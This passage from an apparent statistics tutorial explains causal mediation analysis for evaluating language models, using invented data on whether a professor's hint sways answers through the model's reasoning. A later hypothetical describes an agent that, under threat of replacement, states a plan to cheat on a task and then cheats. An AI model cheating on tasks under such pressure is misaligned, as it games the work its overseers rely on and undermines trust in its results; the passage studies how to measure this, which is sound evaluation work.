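Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2019), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, argue that having two splits is not a defect. Expecting a single answer means assuming that the total effect consists of two separate parts that do not interact, and nothing guarantees this. They recommend choosing a split according to the research question. To test whether any of the effect runs through the mediator, they suggest the split into pure direct and total indirect effects. With this split, researchers take a direct effect for granted and measure what the mediator adds. If the mediator adds nothing, the pure direct effect equals the total effect.

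This suits an evaluator who already knows that a model can respond to a hint directly and wants to know whether the reasoning matters too. The other split suits an evaluator who assumes that the hint acts through the reasoning and wants to know whether it also affects the answer directly. A safety team that relies on reading the reasoning might start from that assumption. In the example, the total direct effect of 1.71 is the hint's effect on the answer when the reasoning is already what the hint would produce. If there is no reason to start from either assumption, it is best to report both splits.

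Each effect also predicts what would happen under a particular change to the system:

- **Replacing the reasoning.** Suppose a filter swapped the hinted reasoning for what the model would have written without the hint, but left the hint in the prompt. B answers would fall from 48% to 27%. The total indirect effect, 2.50, measures this fall.
- **Deleting the hint before the answer.** Suppose instead that the model reasoned with the hint, and the system then removed the hint from the prompt. B answers would fall from 48% to 35%, which the total direct effect of 1.71 measures.
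- **Passing the reasoning on.** Suppose an agent saved its hinted reasoning and later used it in answering a prompt without the hint. B answers would rise from 12.5% to 35%, and the pure indirect effect of 3.77 measures this rise.

So an evaluator choosing between the first two remedies should compare the two "total" effects, although they belong to different splits. Here, replacing the reasoning prevents more of the hint's influence than deleting the hint would. Doing both would return the model to 12.5%, an odds ratio of 6.46, so multiplying the two effects (1.71 × 2.50 = 4.28) understates the combined benefit.

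*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for the internal components of language models. It treats a set of components as the mediator and compares runs on two prompts. The total indirect effect measures how *necessary* the components are by how much of the behaviour disappears when only they take their values from the other prompt. The pure indirect effect measures how *sufficient* they are by how much of the behaviour returns when only they are restored.

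Testing whether something is necessary can understate its effect when something else can do the same job. GPT-2, an early language model, has a group of components that help it pick the right name to complete a sentence, and a backup group that takes over if the first is disabled. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report a total indirect effect of 0.14 for the main group and 0.74 for the backups. When they also stopped later components from compensating, the order reversed, to 1.16 for the main group and 0.60 for the backups. Written reasoning can look unimportant for the same reason. If the model would follow the professor's hint whenever the reasoning did not support B, replacing the reasoning would change little, even though the reasoning written with the hint would have been enough on its own to produce B.

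### Why the two pure effects do not multiply to the total

Multiplying the two pure effects in the example gives 2.59 × 3.77 = 9.76, well above the total effect of 6.46. Both pure effects start from the cell with no hint and unhinted reasoning. The pure direct effect changes only the prompt and the pure indirect effect changes only the reasoning, so neither includes how the effect of one change depends on the other. Changing the reasoning multiplies the odds by 3.77 when the prompt has no hint, but by only 2.50 when it does. Multiplying 9.76 by the ratio of these, 2.50/3.77 or about 0.66, gives the total of 6.46.

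In percentage points, the pure effects add up to 14.5 + 22.5 = 37, against a total of 35.5. VanderWeele's four-way decomposition, which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out, gives the difference a name. With "does not argue for B" as the reference value, the total has four parts:

- The controlled direct effect is 15 points.
- The *reference interaction* is −0.5 points. It arises because 10% of the reasoning argues for B even without the hint, and the hint has a smaller effect there.
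- The *mediated interaction* is −1.5 points. It arises because the hint makes more of the reasoning argue for B, which weakens the hint's own direct effect.
- The pure indirect effect is 22.5 points.

The first two parts make up the pure direct effect, so the sum of the two pure effects leaves out only the mediated interaction. Each split assigns the mediated interaction to whichever effect comes second, so on this scale a "total" effect is its "pure" version plus the mediated interaction.

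The product of the pure effects can also be smaller than the total effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein, and the disease is cured only when both are present. Both pure effects are therefore nil, even though the drug works. A model could behave like this if it answered B 90% of the time when it had both the hint and the hinted reasoning, and 10% of the time otherwise. The total odds ratio would be 81 and both pure effects would be 1. If instead either the hint or the hinted reasoning were enough to bring B to 90%, the total would still be 81, but each pure effect would also be 81, and their product would be 6,561.

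Different works use the same names for different effects, so it is easy to multiply or add the wrong pair. Pearl's indirect effect is the pure one, because it keeps the exposure at its reference level. To get the total effect, he starts with the direct effect and subtracts the indirect effect of the reverse change, from hint to no hint. On the odds-ratio scale, this means dividing the direct effect, 2.59, by the reverse indirect effect, 0.40, which gives about 6.46. The 0.40 is the reciprocal of the total indirect effect, 2.50.

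*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines the "natural indirect effect" with the treatment present, which makes it the total indirect effect, and notes that the version with the treatment absent does not complete the decomposition. Caubet and colleagues also use the name for the total version. So do Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who note in a footnote that their "pure indirect effect" is what Pearl called natural. Nguyen and colleagues avoid "pure" and "total" because readers confuse the total indirect effect with the total effect.

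In their study of the Stanford professor's hint, Zaman and Srivastava measure the direct effect with the unhinted reasoning in place and the indirect effect with the unhinted question in place. Both are pure effects, so they may not add up to the hint's total effect on the probability of the hinted answer. If there is a mediated interaction, dividing the indirect effect by the sum of the two does not give the share of the total effect that ran through the reasoning.

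## Fitting logistic models and computing the effects

When each run has only a prompt, one label for the reasoning and one for the answer, an evaluator can compute every effect by hand from the counts. Regression is useful when the questions differ in ways that affect both the reasoning and the answer, because it can adjust for several differences at once, while splitting the counts by type of question would soon leave too few runs in each group. The method needs two regressions, one for the answer and one for the reasoning.

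### The two regressions

The *outcome model* predicts the answer from the prompt, the reasoning and their product:

log odds of Y=1 = t0 + t1·X + t2·M + t3·X·M

The *mediator model* predicts the reasoning from the prompt:

log odds of M=1 = b0 + b1·X

Fitting them to the 2,000 runs of the professor example gives these coefficients.

| Coefficient | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| t0 | −2.944 | log odds of B with no hint and no argument for B, log(0.05/0.95) |
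| t1 | 1.558 | the hint multiplies the odds of B by 4.75 when the reasoning does not argue for B |
| t2 | 4.331 | an argument for B multiplies the odds of B by 76 when there is no hint |
| t3 | −0.747 | the hint's odds ratio is 0.47 times as large when the reasoning argues for B (2.25 against 4.75) |
| b0 | −2.197 | log odds that unhinted reasoning argues for B, log(0.10/0.90) |
| b1 | 1.792 | the hint multiplies the odds that the reasoning argues for B by 6 |

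Each model gives a probability of e^s/(1+e^s), where s is the sum of the coefficients that apply. For a hinted run whose reasoning argues for B, all four t's apply and sum to about 2.197, which gives a probability of 0.90, the same as the share in the data. Both models fit the data exactly because each has as many coefficients as there are groups of runs, four in the outcome model and two in the mediator model.

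The fitted probabilities then go into the mediation formula, as in what Caubet and colleagues call the exact approach. These probabilities match the shares in the data, so the effects equal those computed from the counts.

### The closed form

Doretti and colleagues rearrange the same calculation so that the effects follow directly from the coefficients. Write h(x,m) for the fitted odds of B with prompt x and reasoning label m, and g(x*) for the fitted odds that the reasoning argues for B under prompt x*. Their formula uses one quantity, the *A-term*:

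```
           e^(t2 + t3·x) · g(x*) · [1 + h(x,0)] + 1 + h(x,1)
A(x,x*) = ---------------------------------------------------
                  g(x*) · [1 + h(x,0)] + 1 + h(x,1)
```

The first index of A is the prompt in the outcome model, and the second is the prompt in the mediator model. For A(1,0), the inputs are h(1,0) = 0.25, h(1,1) = 9, g(0) = 1/9 and e^(t2+t3) = 36. The numerator is 36 × 1/9 × 1.25 + 10 = 15 and the denominator is 1/9 × 1.25 + 10 = 10.139, so A(1,0) = 1.479. The other three values are A(0,0) = 2.714, A(1,1) = 3.692 and A(0,1) = 10.231.

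| Effect | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pure direct | e^t1 × A(1,0)/A(0,0) | 4.75 × 1.479/2.714 = 2.59 |
| Total indirect | A(1,1)/A(1,0) | 3.692/1.479 = 2.50 |
| Total direct | e^t1 × A(1,1)/A(0,1) | 4.75 × 3.692/10.231 = 1.71 |
| Pure indirect | A(0,1)/A(0,0) | 10.231/2.714 = 3.77 |

The A-term is the odds of B with prompt x and the reasoning from prompt x*, divided by the odds of B with prompt x if no reasoning argued for B. For A(1,0), this is 0.3699/0.25.

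The closed form also shows when an effect disappears. If the reasoning label has no influence on the answer (t2 = t3 = 0), every A-term is 1, so both indirect effects are 1. If the hint does not change how often the reasoning argues for B (b1 = 0), the second index makes no difference, and both indirect effects are also 1. If the hint has no influence on the answer at either value of the label (t1 = t3 = 0), both direct effects are 1.

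### Adding covariates

If B is a tempting wrong option on some questions, the model will argue for B and answer B more often on them, whatever the prompt. The pooled counts would then overstate the reasoning's influence on the answer. To adjust for differences between questions, the evaluator adds question-level covariates to both regressions, such as the subject, the difficulty, or how often the model answered B in a separate set of unhinted runs. Each covariate must be fixed before the model starts to reason, which rules out the length of the reasoning because the hint may change it.

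*Exact Mediation Analysis for Binary Outcomes* (Caubet, Samoilenko and colleagues, 2023) documents ExactMed, an R package that computes the exact effects. The package's tutorial, *The ExactMed functions*, shows how much the choice of covariates can change the estimates, using 1,000 simulated observations and models without an interaction. With no covariates, the indirect odds ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 0.94). With two covariates in both regressions, it was 0.99 (0.89 to 1.11), so the apparent indirect effect disappeared. The effect reappeared when one of the two covariates was omitted from only the outcome model, with an odds ratio of 0.89 (0.80 to 0.98). The tutorial advises against using different covariates in the two models unless there is a good reason to think the omitted one is irrelevant.

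Once the models contain covariates, the effects depend on the covariates' values. Doretti and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina that randomly allocated small loans among 995 people. The mediator was owning a business, and the outcome was later getting other credit. For a 37-year-old with no other loans, the pure direct odds ratio was 6.65 without a university degree and 6.80 with one, even though the model had no product term for education. The total indirect effect was 1.06 in both cases.

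These differences are tiny, but a benchmark that mixes trivial and very hard questions could produce larger ones. By default, ExactMed reports the effects at the average value of each covariate. The alternative is to compute the four probabilities for every question, average each over the questions, and then form the odds. The results can differ because odds ratios do not average in a simple way. The second method is usually better for a benchmark because it describes the whole set of questions, while the first describes a question of average difficulty in the average subject, which may not exist.

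### Dropping the interaction

Analysts often leave out the product term to keep the model simple. In the example, omitting it forces the hint to have the same odds ratio, 3.87, whatever the reasoning contains.

| Effect | With the product term | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct, M = 0 | 4.75 | 3.87 |
| Controlled direct, M = 1 | 2.25 | 3.87 |
| Pure direct | 2.59 | 2.49 |
| Total indirect | 2.50 | 2.60 |
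| Total direct | 1.71 | 1.88 |
| Pure indirect | 3.77 | 3.43 |

The natural effects change by less than 10%, but the estimated effect of the hint on runs that already argue for B is badly wrong. The total effect is 6.46 in both columns, so checking it would not reveal the error. The coefficient's odds ratio of 3.87 can be read as the natural direct effect only when the outcome is rare.

Dropping the product term can cause a larger error. In the ExactMed tutorial's data, with both covariates included, it moved the direct effect from 2.25 to 1.92 and the indirect effect from 0.89 to 0.99. But Rijnhart and colleagues found almost no interaction in the school smoking programme and concluded that the simpler model would have been sufficient there.

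In *Estimating the natural indirect effect and the mediation proportion*, Cheng, Spiegelman and Li (2021) omit the interaction term, arguing that few interactions in public health replicate across studies. That argument doesn't apply well to hints, because a hint probably has less effect once the reasoning has reached an answer. It is safer to keep the term even when it isn't statistically significant, because a real interaction will often fail to reach significance in a modest sample.

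### Comparing or multiplying coefficients

An older shortcut is to fit the outcome model twice, with and without the mediator, and take the change in the prompt's coefficient as the indirect effect. In the example, the hint's odds ratio is 6.46 without M and 3.87 with M but no product term. Their ratio is 1.67, well below both the total indirect effect of 2.50 and the pure indirect effect of 3.77.

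The shortcut can also produce the false indirect effects that Rijnhart and colleagues warn about. Suppose the reasoning supports B half the time under either prompt, so the hint does not change the reasoning. Without the hint, the model answers B 80% of the time when the reasoning supports B and 20% of the time when it doesn't. With the hint, these figures are 96% and 60%. The hint multiplies the odds of B by 6 in both groups. Overall, however, the hint raises the share of B answers from 50% to 78%, an odds ratio of 3.55. The shortcut gives an indirect effect of 3.55/6 = 0.59, which wrongly suggests that the reasoning reduced the hint's effect. The mediation formula correctly gives 1, meaning no indirect effect.

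Another shortcut multiplies the hint's coefficient in the mediator model by the reasoning's coefficient in the outcome model. Without the product term, these coefficients are 1.79 and 3.84, and exponentiating their product gives an indirect odds ratio of about 970, compared with a total effect of 6.46. Rijnhart and colleagues explain that the two coefficients are on different scales. The first is a change in the log odds of the mediator, and the second is the effect of moving the mediator from 0 to 1. They get closer by replacing the first coefficient with the change in the mediator's probability, which is 0.30 here and gives an indirect odds ratio of 3.16. In the smoking programme, the indirect odds ratio was 0.78 with the causal method, 0.29 with the product using log odds, and 0.87 with the product using the change in probability. The exact formula needs only the same two regressions,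 so there is little reason to use either product.

### Standard errors

Each effect combines up to six coefficients, so its uncertainty can't be read from a regression table. The *delta method* approximates that uncertainty from the coefficients' standard errors and how steeply the effect changes with each coefficient. The analyst calculates confidence limits for the logarithm of the odds ratio, then exponentiates them. If all 2,000 runs in the example were independent, the 95% interval would be 2.10 to 3.20 for the pure direct effect and 2.19 to 2.85 for the total indirect effect.

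The *bootstrap* draws a new dataset of the same size from the original with replacement, refits both regressions, and recomputes the effects, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. The bootstrap takes longer but does not assume that the estimates follow a bell curve.

Cheng and colleagues compared the two methods in simulations where about 3% of unexposed observations had the outcome and the models had no interaction. With at least 1,000 observations, the exact indirect effect had little bias and its intervals covered the true value about as often as they should. In smaller samples, the bootstrap intervals were more accurate. The estimated share of the effect that is mediated had little bias only with about 5,000 observations or 200 cases of the outcome, and its delta intervals sometimes covered the true value less than 80% of the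 time. Researchers evaluating rare misconduct should therefore plan around the number of cases they expect, because thousands of runs may contain only a few dozen.

### Runs on the same question are not independent

These calculations treat the 2,000 runs as independent, but the runs might come from only 50 questions, with 20 runs per question under each prompt. If the model nearly always answers B on some questions and never on others, repeated runs on the same question add very little information, and the intervals above are too narrow.

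Resampling questions instead of runs fixes this. Each time the bootstrap draws a question, it takes all of that question's runs under both prompts. The following R code does this for a table called `runs`, with columns `question`, `X`, `M`, `Y` and a covariate `difficulty`. It averages the four probabilities over the questions, assuming an equal number of runs per question.

```r
effects <- function(d) {
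  fy <- glm(Y ~ X * M + difficulty, binomial, d)
  fm <- glm(M ~ X + difficulty, binomial, d)
  odds <- function(x, xs) {
    m  <- predict(fm, transform(d, X = xs), type = "response")
    y1 <- predict(fy, transform(d, X = x, M = 1), type = "response")
    y0 <- predict(fy, transform(d, X = x, M = 0), type = "response")
    p  <- mean(y1 * m + y0 * (1 - m))
    p / (1 - p)
  }
  c(pure_direct    = odds(1, 0) / odds(0, 0),
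    total_indirect = odds(1, 1) / odds(1, 0),
    total_direct   = odds(1, 1) / odds(0, 1),
    pure_indirect  = odds(0, 1) / odds(0, 0))
}

by_question <- split(runs, runs$question)
draws <- replicate(2000,
  effects(do.call(rbind, sample(by_question, replace = TRUE))))
apply(draws, 1, quantile, c(0.025, 0.975))
```

With fewer than about 40 questions, even these intervals tend to be too narrow, because such a small sample can't represent the variety of questions the evaluator cares about.

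### How many questions and how many runs

For a fixed number of runs, more questions usually give more precision than more runs per question. Take the 48% of hinted runs that end in B, and suppose that half of the variance comes from differences between questions. The standard error of the 48% with 1,000 hinted runs would then be:

| Questions | Hinted runs per question | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
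| 50 | 20 | 5.1 points |
| 200 | 5 | 2.7 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 points |

With 50 questions, the error would not fall below 5.0 points no matter how many runs were added. Comparing prompts on the same questions gives a somewhat smaller error, because stable differences between questions partly cancel.

One run per question is still a poor design for mediation. If the model argues for B and answers B, a single run can't show whether the argument affected the answer or the model would have answered B anyway. Repeated runs help because they show whether answers to the same question differ when the reasoning differs. A few hundred questions with five to ten runs under each prompt is a reasonable start. A pilot can then show which group of runs is the smallest. In the example, the smallest group is the 100 unhinted runs that argue for B, and the estimates of both the pure indirect and total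 direct effects rely heavily on it.

The runs also have to vary. At a sampling temperature of zero, the model always picks its most likely next word, so repeated runs are nearly identical and add almost no information.

### Groups in which every answer is the same

Models often answer so consistently that one group of runs has only one outcome. If all 400 hinted runs that argue for B had ended in B, instead of 360, the odds in that group would be infinite, and so would t3. Statisticians call this *separation*. The software usually stops at a large coefficient with an enormous standard error, sometimes without a clear warning.

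This affects the natural effects less than the coefficients. The fitted probability for the group is 1, and the mediation formula gives a pure direct effect of 2.72 and a total indirect effect of 2.79. Only the controlled direct effect at M = 1 is infinite. The delta method can fail, however, and the bootstrap interval leaves out the uncertainty about the group, because if every run in it answered B, every resample will show 100% as well. This hardly matters with 400 runs, but with six the true rate could plausibly be as low as 61%.

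ExactMed offers *Firth's penalty*, which keeps the coefficients finite by pulling them slightly towards less extreme values. If the model includes the product term and has no covariates, this is the same as adding half a run to each outcome in each group. Six B answers out of six become 6.5 out of 7, or 93%, and 400 out of 400 become 99.9%. In the tutorial's data, which had no separation, the penalty only changed the direct effect from 2.25 to 2.23. But it can distort a rare outcome. Zero cases in ten runs become 4.5%, which could be far above the true rate. If the penalty changes an effect noticeably, the evaluator needs more runs in the sparse group.

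Giving every question its own intercept would adjust for all stable differences between questions, but it would also make separation much more common. Any question with the same answer in all its runs gets an infinite intercept. A model that treats the intercepts as draws from a common distribution avoids this, but it requires an assumption about that distribution.

### Groups with no runs at all

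A group with no runs is a more serious problem, because there is no data from which to estimate its probability. *Positivity*, or overlap, is the requirement that the necessary groups contain runs. Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) describe this requirement for natural effects in *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses*. Combining the hinted prompt with unhinted reasoning requires that each kind of reasoning that occurs without the hint also occurs with it. The reverse is required to combine the unhinted prompt with hinted reasoning.

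So the evaluator can sometimes estimate one split but not the other. If a very strong hint made all the reasoning argue for B, there would be no runs in which the model answered the hinted prompt after other reasoning. The evaluator could then estimate the total direct and pure indirect effects, but not the pure direct and total indirect effects. The reverse is true when M records a mention of the hint.

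If no unhinted run argues for B, R reports the interaction coefficient as missing but still makes predictions as though it were zero. The resulting effect depends on an assumption that we cannot check against the data. The first diagnostic is therefore to print the table of counts by X, M and Y before fitting anything.

A full table can still hide gaps on particular kinds of question. For instance, hinted reasoning about chemistry might always argue for B, so that the regression has to borrow from history questions to guess what would happen otherwise. Chatton and colleagues look for such gaps with decision trees, which split the data into subgroups by their covariates. Applied to hints, their procedure would go as follows:

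1. Within the hinted runs, grow trees that predict the reasoning label from one covariate at a time, then from pairs.
2. Flag any subgroup of reasonable size (they use 1% of the sample) where a label is rarer than 5/(√n × ln n). With 1,000 hinted runs, this threshold is 2.3%.
3. Check the same subgroup among the unhinted runs. If the label is also rare there, ignore the flag, because the formula gives that combination almost no weight.
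4. Repeat with the prompts exchanged to check the other mixed case.

They tried this on 6,224 university students, asking whether religious involvement mediated the effect of childhood violence on later dating violence. One mixed case had gaps in several small subgroups and the other had none, so they chose the split that used the case without gaps. Their R package, port, checks for these gaps.

If a gap arose by chance, more runs may fill it, or the regression can extrapolate from similar questions. If the combination is impossible, as when unhinted reasoning would have to mention a hint, no statistical method can help and the evaluator has to estimate a different effect. Pasting the reasoning produced under one prompt after the other prompt can fill some gaps that ordinary runs never would fill.

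### Software

ExactMed is the package closest to the method described here. It includes the interaction by default and reports the pure direct, total indirect and total effects, along with both controlled direct effects, as odds ratios, risk ratios and differences in probability. Swapping the values given for the two prompts (`a1` and `a0`) and taking the reciprocals of the results gives the other split. Its companion function `exactmed_cat` accepts a mediator with several categories, which suits reasoning coded as a combination of features. The package requires complete data. Its bootstrap resamples individual observations, so computing intervals for repeated runs on the same questions requires a loop like the one above.

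The package CMAverse (Shi, Choirat and colleagues 2021, *CMAverse*) covers more methods. *The R package CMAverse* lists six approaches, two of which can handle a variable that the prompt affects and that in turn affects both the reasoning and the answer. The package also provides the four-way decomposition. Its regression approach can either use closed-form formulas or predict the counterfactual outcomes from the fitted models. The choice matters for a yes-or-no outcome, because the closed-form formulas are then approximations that assume the outcome is rare. According to *cmest_rb*, the default is prediction, with intervals from 200 bootstrap resamples. Two hundred is too few for a final result, because only about five resamples lie beyond each limit.

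Another R package, *regmedint*, implements Valeri and VanderWeele's closed-form formulas, and its results for a common outcome need the same caution. Cheng and colleagues' *mediateP* implements the methods in their paper, which include exact formulas but leave out the interaction.

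## Checking the rare-outcome assumption

Many published mediation analyses use simpler formulas than the exact ones. The best known, by Valeri and VanderWeele, assume a rare outcome and are built into the SAS procedure CAUSALMED and the Stata module PARAMED. Serious misconduct by language models is usually rare, but overall rarity isn't enough to justify the assumption. An outcome can be rare overall and still be common after one kind of reasoning, and then the simpler formulas can be badly wrong.

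### Replacing probabilities with odds

The approximation relies on a small probability being nearly equal to its odds. Putting the odds h(x,m) where the mediation formula has the probability of B with prompt x and reasoning label m gives

P(Y(x, M(x*)) = 1) ≈ h(x,1) × P(M=1 | X=x*) + h(x,0) × P(M=0 | X=x*)

If the outcome is rare, this sum is small too, so the approximation treats it as the odds of B and divides one sum by another to get each effect. In terms of the regression coefficients, with g(x*) for the odds that the reasoning argues for B under prompt x*, the effects are:

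| Effect | Approximate formula |
|---|---|
| Pure direct | e^t1 × [1 + e^(t2+t3)·g(0)] / [1 + e^t2·g(0)] |
| Total indirect | [1 + e^(t2+t3)·g(1)] / [1 + e^(t2+t3)·g(0)] × [1 + g(0)] / [1 + g(1)] |
| Total direct | e^t1 × [1 + e^(t2+t3)·g(1)] / [1 + e^t2·g(1)] |
| Pure indirect | [1 + e^t2·g(1)] / [1 + e^t2·g(0)] × [1 + g(0)] / [1 + g(1)] |

The intercept t0, which sets how common the outcome is, cancels out of these formulas. They therefore give the same effects for a common outcome as for a rare one, and their output does not show whether the rare-outcome assumption has failed. The controlled direct effects are correct either way because they need no approximation.

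In the professor example, g(0) is 1/9, g(1) is 2/3, e^t2 is 76 and e^(t2+t3) is 36. The pure direct effect is 4.75 × 5/9.44 = 2.51, and the total indirect effect is 25/5 × 1.11/1.67 = 3.33.

The error arises because the approximation converts each probability to odds and then averages the odds, whereas the exact method averages the probabilities before converting to odds. Odds rise steeply as a probability approaches 1, so the average of the odds is too high whenever the probabilities differ. For the hinted prompt with hinted reasoning, the exact odds are 0.92, but the average of the odds is 3.75. The approximation starts by treating this average as a probability, which cannot exceed 1.

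All four cells of the example are too high, by a factor of 3.13 with no hint and unhinted reasoning, 3.04 with the hint and unhinted reasoning, 3.03 with no hint and hinted reasoning, and 4.06 with the hint and hinted reasoning. The pure direct effect is the ratio of the second cell to the first, and it is nearly right by luck because their errors almost cancel. The total indirect effect is the ratio of the fourth cell to the second, and it is a third too large.

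The approximation also depends on which answer the analyst codes as 1. If Y = 1 means "not B", the exact odds ratios become their reciprocals, but the approximate ones do not. The last column gives the approximate ratios under this coding, inverted for comparison.

| Effect | Exact | Approximate, Y = 1 for B | Approximate, Y = 1 for "not B", inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure direct | 2.59 | 2.51 | 4.74 |
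| Total indirect | 2.50 | 3.33 | 1.48 |
| Total direct | 1.71 | 2.30 | 4.70 |
| Pure indirect | 3.77 | 3.65 | 1.49 |
| Total effect | 6.46 | 8.38 | 7.01 |

With the same data, the reasoning seems to matter more than the direct path under one coding and much less under the other.

### Misconduct that is rare until the model plans it

The hinted answer is clearly not rare, since the model gives it in 48% of hinted runs. With misconduct, rarity is easier to misjudge. Suppose an evaluator tests whether pressure in the prompt, such as a threat of replacement, makes an agent cheat on a task. The mediator is whether the reasoning states a plan to cheat. The numbers are again invented.

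| Prompt | Reasoning | Share of that prompt's runs | Probability of cheating | Odds of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | states a plan | 0.1% | 80% | 4 |
| No pressure | does not | 99.9% | 0.05% | 0.0005 |
| Pressure | states a plan | 1% | 90% | 9 |
| Pressure | does not | 99% | 0.1% | 0.001 |

The agent cheats in 0.13% of runs without pressure and 1.0% of runs with it. From these figures alone, an analyst would conclude that cheating is rare and use the approximation.

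| Effect | Exact | Approximate |
|---|---|---|
| Pure direct | 1.46 | 2.22 |
| Total indirect | 5.30 | 9.10 |
| Total effect | 7.76 | 20.2 |

The approximate total effect is more than two and a half times too large. In 100,000 runs under each prompt, the agent would cheat about 130 times without pressure and 999 times with it, which is about a 7.7-fold increase rather than a twentyfold one.

Samoilenko and Lefebvre (2021), in *Parametric Regression-Based Causal Mediation Analysis of Binary Outcomes and Binary Mediators*, point out that the approximation relies on the rare-outcome assumption more than once. It first replaces the probability in each group with the odds, written as an exponential, and then treats a ratio of probabilities as an odds ratio. The second step is harmless here because cheating stays below 1% in all four combinations of prompt and reasoning. The first step causes the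 problem, because in the groups with a plan the formula uses odds of 9 and 4 in place of probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8.

Those groups contain few runs but most of the cheating. Of the 130 unpressured runs in which the agent cheats, 80 follow a plan. Pressure raises cheating after a plan from 80% to 90%, an increase of one eighth, but it raises the odds from 4 to 9. The approximation therefore implies that cheating more than doubles, which is impossible when it already happens 80% of the time. If pressure were applied but the reasoning stayed the same, the number of runs with cheating would rise from about 130 to 190, in line with the exact direct effect of 1.46.

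### The dispute over strata

Epidemiologists have argued about this situation. In 2018, Samoilenko, Blais and Lefebvre simulated data resembling birth records, in which the outcome was rare overall but not in every group defined by the exposure and the mediator. Valeri and VanderWeele's estimator was biased in these simulations, while the exact estimator that Samoilenko and colleagues proposed was unbiased.

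The argument continued a year later in the *American Journal of Epidemiology*, where Samoilenko and Lefebvre published *Point* (2019). It concerned the formulas for risk ratios (ratios of probabilities) that Ananth and VanderWeele had introduced in 2011. They had specified a log-binomial model, which models the logarithm of a probability, for the mediator, but *Point* showed that their formulas belonged to a logistic model.

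VanderWeele, Valeri and Ananth replied in a companion "Counterpoint". They accepted, according to Samoilenko and Lefebvre, that the outcome must be rare within groups formed by the covariates and the mediator, not only overall. Samoilenko and Lefebvre answered that this requirement is questionable when the mediator is strongly associated with the outcome.

Doretti and colleagues reach the same condition by showing that their exact formula for the pure direct effect approaches the approximate one as the probability of the outcome goes to zero in every combination of exposure and mediator. The total indirect effect requires a slightly weaker condition. Its formula compares two kinds of reasoning under the same prompt, so the outcome has to be rare only in the two groups with the exposure present.

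Samoilenko and Lefebvre's view that the condition is unlikely to hold is the more convincing one for evaluations of misconduct. An evaluator chooses "states a plan to cheat" as the mediator because plans tend to lead to cheating. If they do, cheating is common after a plan and the condition fails. The condition is most likely to hold when the mediator has little effect on cheating.

### How large the errors are in simulations

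Samoilenko and Lefebvre tested the approximation on 1,000 simulated samples of 5,000 people each. The exposure raised the frequency of the mediator from 10% to 20%. In one scenario, the probability of the outcome was 50% among people with both the exposure and the mediator, but between 3% and 8% in the other three groups, so the overall figure was only 8.3%. On average, the approximation estimated the direct effect at 4.66, compared with a true value of 3.51, and the total effect at 7.25, compared with 5.10. Its 95% confidence intervals for the total effect contained the true value in only about a quarter of the samples.

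In a second scenario, the approximation made the opposite kind of error and almost entirely hid a protective direct effect. The true odds ratio for that effect was 0.75, but the approximation gave 0.99. The estimate of the total effect was 20% too large when the outcome was common in every group (30% to 80%), but 42% too large when it was common in only one. The overall frequency of an outcome is therefore a poor guide to the size of the error.

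Caubet and colleagues extended the comparison to case-control studies, in which researchers recruit people with and without a disease separately. For each of five scenarios, they drew 1,000 samples with equal numbers of cases and controls. These samples have a much higher proportion of cases than the population, so the analysis has to correct for the difference. One correction weights cases and controls back to their true proportions, and another fits the mediator model to the controls alone. The next table gives average estimates from samples of 1,000 people in the scenario where the outcome was rare overall but not within groups.

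| Effect | True value | Exact, weighted | Approximate, weighted | Approximate, controls only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3.53 | 3.62 | 5.04 | 4.89 |
| Indirect | 1.46 | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.10 |
| Total | 5.15 | 5.30 | 7.90 | 5.26 |

The controls-only version gets the total effect almost exactly right but understates the indirect effect. The total is accurate because averaging the odds over only the runs in which the outcome did not occur gives the overall odds exactly. In the professor example, this version gives a direct effect of 3.15 and an indirect effect of 2.05, while the exact values are 2.59 and 2.50. The two estimates still multiply to the correct total of 6.46.

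The other scenarios show when the choice of formula matters:

- **Rare in every group.** Both corrected versions of the approximation were within 2% of the true values.
- **Common, with weak effects.** The true direct and indirect odds ratios were 1.10 and 0.94, and the approximations were again within 2%.
- **Common, with strong effects.** The weighted approximation made the direct effect 28% too large and the indirect effect 17% too small. These errors partly cancelled, so the total was only 6% too large.

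The weighted exact method was within 3% for every effect in all five scenarios. Caubet and colleagues recommend it wherever the outcome may not be rare.

In their analysis of real data, the outcome is rare at every level of the mediator, whereas a written plan can make cheating very likely. They studied invasive ovarian cancer, which they took to have an annual incidence of 13.5 per 100,000, with long-term use of oral contraceptives as the exposure and the lifetime number of ovulations as the mediator. The weighted exact and approximate methods both gave a direct effect of 0.650 and an indirect effect of 0.878.

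### How rare is rare enough

Cheng and colleagues note that there is no clear cut-off for a rare outcome. They give 10% as an example and report that some authors use 2%. In their own simulations, the approximation worked well when fewer than 5% of the unexposed had the outcome. But their total odds ratios were at most 2, which implies that their mediators multiplied the odds of a rare outcome by roughly five at most. In the cheating example, a plan multiplies the odds by about 8,000 when there is no pressure, so a threshold that worked in their simulations could fail completely here.

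Researchers often apply the cut-off to the outcome's overall prevalence. *Early sexual initiation and risky sexual practices* (2020), a study of young adults in Taiwan, used logistic regression for outcomes with a prevalence below 10% and a different model for the rest. *Causal Mediation Analysis* (2025), a methods paper in genetics, describes the assumption as "usually < 10% prevalence". Both the cheating example and its 2% version would pass this test.

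Rijnhart and colleagues correctly state that the outcome must occur in 10% or less of people in every combination of exposure and mediator. Their school smoking data don't meet this rule, because more than half of the pupils who intended to smoke went on to do so. The product of their approximate direct and indirect effects, 0.70 and 0.77, is 0.54, but the overall odds ratio is 0.60.

If an analyst applies the cut-off to each group, we can calculate the error it allows, because the odds equal the probability p multiplied by 1/(1−p).

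| Probability in the group | Odds ÷ probability |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 |
| 5% | 1.05 |
| 10% | 1.11 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 10 |

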